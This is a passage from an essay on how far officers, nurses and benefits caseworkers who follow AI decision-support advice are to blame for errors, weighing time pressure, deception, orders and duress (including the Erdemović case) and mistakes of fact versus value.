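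Time pressure can affect both external influence and a person's capacity to respond to reasons. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower, reflective thinking. People in a hurry tend to build the best story they can from the information they have and overlook what is missing. The officer sees the software's target but may not see the reason against striking it. If capacity depends on circumstances, as Vargas holds, the officer may be unable to respond to that reason while he is hurried.

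Commanders often defend the pressure to decide quickly as a military necessity. French and Lindsay point out that this depends on whether faster decisions actually bring an advantage, which is an empirical question. If they don't, the officer who had to decide quickly has as good an excuse as before, but whoever imposed the pace has a weaker one.

If the officer can't check the data, he may never learn of a reason that he would be able to respond to. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* mentions choosing a breakfast cereal, a career and a target in the same sentence. It argues that human oversight is plausible if people keep their own sources of information, but may be an illusion if they rely on the same inputs as the machine. The caseworker can phone the landlord, but an officer who sees only the footage that the software analysed has no independent source.

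Deception by an enemy seems the most distinctively military of these conditions. Benefit claimants sometimes forge letters, but an army may study its opponent's software and change its own methods to defeat it. Deception can also weaken the evidence that protects innocent people. Suppose that half of the buildings the software outlines are weapons stores and half are medical depots, and that 90 per cent of the depots have a charity's report on file. If only 1 per cent of the stores have one, a building with a report is about 99 per cent likely to be a depot. If the enemy plants false reports for 45 per cent of its stores, that likelihood falls to 67 per cent. The false reports leave the officer's capacity unchanged but make a report a weaker reason to treat the building as a depot.

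It is still a sufficient reason not to strike, because the chance that the building is a store is now one in three, far short of the 99 per cent he needs. Deception makes it harder for him to be sure of anything, which usually counts against acting. The enemy's lying is not a reason to trust the outline.

Officers may also lack feedback, since they may never learn what was in a building they destroyed. The advice then keeps whatever influence it had at the start, as it does in a benefits office whose staff never hear about appeals. Over several years, the capacity for moral judgement might also suffer. Filler cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who thinks moral judgement depends on practice, and Filler warns that it may weaken when checklists and prompts replace it. That could happen as easily in a benefits office as in an army.

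Finally, the people in the depot can't contest the decision. This increases the care owed to them, since nobody else will speak up for them, and deprives the officer of information. In one of Greipl's examples, software that looks for threatening movements misidentifies a disabled civilian because her gait or walking aid didn't appear in its training data. A claimant misjudged in a similar way by a program could ring the office and explain.

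### Four decisions compared

The usual comparison is between a calm civilian and a hurried soldier, so any difference could come from either the military setting or the time pressure. Two more cases help to separate these factors. In one, a nurse in an overrun hospital ward has about a minute for each of sixty patients. Her software has ranked a woman with jaw pain as a low priority, but the pain comes from a heart attack. In the other, a military planner has several days to study a building that software has proposed as a target.

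| | Unhurried benefits ruling | Triage in an overrun ward | Planner with days | Officer with seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Hours | A minute | Days | Seconds |
| Evidence besides the software's | The letter, or a call to the landlord | The patient's own face and voice | New footage or another source, if he asks | Usually none |
| Deliberate deception | Occasional | Rare | Likely | Likely |
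| Can the person affected object? | Yes | Usually, if she is conscious | No | No |
| Can someone correct a mistake? | Often, on appeal | Yes, if the nurse looks again soon | Yes, until the strike | No |

The nurse and the officer who has only seconds to decide are alike in the features that most affect capacity. If she fails to see that jaw pain matters, her excuse is much like his, and far better than that of a caseworker with a free afternoon. The military planner, like the caseworker, can read the whole file, ask for more information and change his mind, so working for an army does not by itself excuse him.

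Brink reaches a similar view of the planner by a different argument. He distinguishes hot combat, which is the fighting itself, from warm combat, where soldiers do wrong between battles, and cold combat, which is far from any battle. His example of warm combat is the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed at least 400 unarmed Vietnamese, and his example of cold combat is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Doris and Murphy would excuse soldiers in all three, but Brink thinks the excuse weakens away from battle. By the same reasoning, the excuse should be stronger wherever exhausted people have only seconds to choose, including in a hospital.

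Some military decisions also closely resemble civilian ones. The ICRC notes that armed forces could use decision support to choose whom to detain and for how long, a decision much like a parole board's. The Nation's *Conditions of Atrocity* argues that the pressures behind the abuse at Abu Ghraib can also exist in ordinary civilian prisons.

But triage is closer to the benefits ruling in how the harm could be prevented. The woman with jaw pain can say that it is getting worse, her husband can fetch the nurse, and the nurse may change the ranking if she walks past again in twenty minutes. None of these remedies exists for the officer's mistake. So the nurse and the officer may deserve similarly little blame, but the people the officer could harm need much more protection before he decides.

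Researchers could test how much the military setting itself affects whether people catch a wrong recommendation. In a hypothetical experiment, 100 people in each of four roles receive a wrong recommendation, and a decisive fact against it is somewhere on the screen. The fact is noticed by 80 caseworkers and 75 military planners, who have time, but by only 35 nurses and 30 officers, who are hurried. Hurry would then reduce the number who notice by 45 in either setting, and the military setting would reduce it by only 5 at either speed. If just 5 officers noticed the fact, hurry would reduce the number by 70 in the military setting, and something about war would be making the effect of hurry worse. The comparison would mean little unless the four tasks were equally hard.

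Until someone has such figures, the argument for continuity is more convincing between cases that share the relevant features. We can reasonably argue from the caseworker to the planner that both can weigh the evidence they have. We can't argue from a driver on a clear road to an officer with seconds to decide. Doubts about that officer give us reason to worry about the nurse, but not about the driver. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on responsibility for civilian deaths, similarly argues that we should consider the environment in which individuals in war make decisions when we judge them. It warns that decent people can become "cooked" when an army pairs them badly with AI.

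### Orders and threats

Obedience to orders may also distinguish the officer from the caseworker. According to Doris and Murphy, military training makes soldiers less independent in their judgement and more respectful of the chain of command. Brink replies that this training also teaches them to spare civilians and use proportionate force. Amoroso and colleagues add that subordinates may copy a superior's lenient attitude to the software, so a commander can increase the software's influence without giving an order.

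International criminal law has had to decide how far such pressure excuses people. Article 33 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers orders from a government or a superior, "whether military or civilian". An order doesn't relieve a person of criminal responsibility unless he meets all of these conditions:

- he had a legal obligation to obey;
- he did not know that the order was unlawful;
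- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The conditions don't include how strongly the person felt compelled to obey, so someone who knows an order is unlawful can't use the defence even if he found it almost impossible to refuse.

A recommendation from software isn't an order, so the officer can't rely on Article 33 merely because the software outlined a building. If his commander had told him to approve everything the software outlined, he could cite that order. A court would then have to decide whether an order to strike without checking the target was manifestly unlawful.

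Duress is a harder test because it adds a threat to authority. In July 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting Muslim men from Srebrenica who had surrendered. He pleaded guilty before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, recalled killing about 70 people. IWPR reported that his lawyers argued he had no choice because he and his family would otherwise have suffered.

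In October 1997, the ICTY's appeal judges ruled by three to two that duress "does not afford a complete defence" to a soldier who has killed innocent people (*Erdemovic case*, 1997). IWPR noted that the court could still consider threats to the soldier's life when sentencing him. Judge Antonio Cassese dissented and discussed earlier cases in which courts had accepted duress as a defence to unlawful killing.

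The dispute shows that legal liability and moral blame can differ. Someone might think that the law should never excuse a soldier for killing prisoners to save his own life, and still think that a soldier who kills under threat of death deserves much less blame than a volunteer. By contrast, Article 31 of the Rome Statute, adopted the following year, allows duress as a defence where a person faces a threat such as imminent death. The defence does not automatically exclude killing, but the person must not intend to cause more harm than he is trying to avoid.

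A threat of death was no complete defence for Erdemović, but he knew that he was shooting prisoners. The officer who relies on a coloured outline doesn't know that the building is a depot. Threats and orders put pressure on a person's will, while bad advice usually misleads him about the facts, so a court could be strict about pressure and still excuse an honest mistake. Erdemović's case is more relevant to a caseworker who knows that a claim is honest but stops it because her manager threatens to dismiss her. A threat to her job is much weaker than a threat to her life, though the wrong she would be doing is smaller too.

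### Mistakes about facts and about values

The difference between misleading someone about facts and misleading him about what matters is central to Talbert and Wolfendale's *War Crimes* (2019). They argue that ignorance of the circumstances can excuse a person, but moral ignorance cannot. Someone who unknowingly serves a friend poisoned food shows no lack of concern for her. A soldier who tortures a prisoner because he sincerely thinks the prisoner deserves it knows he is hurting the prisoner, and shows too little concern for him. For the same reason, they don't think acting under orders is by itself a ground for milder punishment.

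Stephen Woodside, a reviewer at the US Military Academy, finds Talbert and Wolfendale's main view plausible but doubts that the line is so clear. They would excuse a torturer who blamelessly believed that only torture could stop a threat to national security. Woodside objects that this torturer also gives his victim's standing less weight than the threat. He also finds it hard to believe that acting from duty is as objectionable as acting from malice.

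If Talbert and Wolfendale are right, the strength of the officer's excuse depends heavily on what kind of advice misled him. He may have an excuse if the software wrongly labelled a depot as a weapons store. He has a much worse one if the software correctly estimated that thirty civilians would die but rated this "acceptable", and he agreed because the rating was green.

Many labels combine the two. Suppose the supplier programs the software to outline a building whenever it is at least 80 per cent likely to be a weapons store. The formula for acting also works in reverse. If *t* is the threshold for recommending a strike, it is the right one only if

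k = t / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 80 per cent, *k* is 4. If the officer treats the outline as a sufficient reason to strike, he is acting as though bombing a depot were only four times as bad as sparing a store. He may never have considered that ratio and might strongly disagree with it. The red flag in the benefits office also has a threshold, so a caseworker who simply follows the flag adopts a view about how bad it is to cut off an honest claimant.

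Outside influence can change judgements of either kind. In experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, which Brink describes, people compared the lengths of lines. Without group pressure, only one person in 35 ever answered wrongly. When Asch's accomplices gave wrong answers first, participants answered wrongly 32 per cent of the time, though some may have repeated the group's answer without believing it. The German jurists who threw loaded dice were judging how much punishment a shoplifter deserved, which is largely a question of value, and an irrelevant number changed their answers too. The two experiments differ too much to show which kind of judgement is easier to influence.

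Everyday and military decisions differ more clearly in how much influence the advice ought to have. An office can count how often a fraud flag is right and work out how far to trust it. Nobody can do the same for a program that rates thirty deaths as acceptable, because no later discovery will show how many deaths were acceptable. Such a program can at best predict what a group of commanders or lawyers would say, and they may be wrong. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, warns that decision support may turn the legal weighing of civilian harm against military advantage into a mere calculation. An officer who relies on the software for facts can still do this weighing himself if the screen shows the estimated deaths separately from any judgment of whether they are acceptable.

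### Whether killing needs a different judgement

Filler thinks that some of the judgement involved in killing can't be automated. He writes that machines don't seek revenge but also can't recognise mercy. Like the philosopher Michael Walzer, he holds that leaders may have to use violence to prevent a greater evil, but are still answerable for the wrong they do. He doesn't reject AI, though, because he thinks a commander who refuses a system that would have spared civilians, just to avoid doing wrong himself, also has to answer for the people who die.

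Much of this also applies outside war. A nurse who gives the last ventilator to one patient has weighed one life against another, and may feel for years that she owed the other patient something. The worry that a machine insults people's dignity by treating them as data applies to people claiming benefits as well as military targets. Killing someone is different from failing to save them, and most people think it needs a stronger justification, but that could mean only that a military officer needs better evidence and should take more care.

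A better candidate for a difference in kind is what remains to be decided once the facts and the law are settled. A caseworker normally has to pay housing support to a claimant who is entitled to it, so she has little left to decide. The law of war permits many attacks that it doesn't require, so an officer who knows that a target is lawful must still decide whether to strike. Suppose his software has correctly identified a lorry full of weapons, and he sees the driver's young son climb into the cab. The attack might still be lawful, because the law allows some harm to civilians if it isn't excessive, but he could wait until the boy gets out.

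The contrast isn't perfect, because some benefits rules let staff make exceptions for hardship, and an officer's orders may leave him no choice. But when he does have a choice, better target recognition can't make it for him. He needs enough time to see the boy, and superiors who won't penalize him for the delay.
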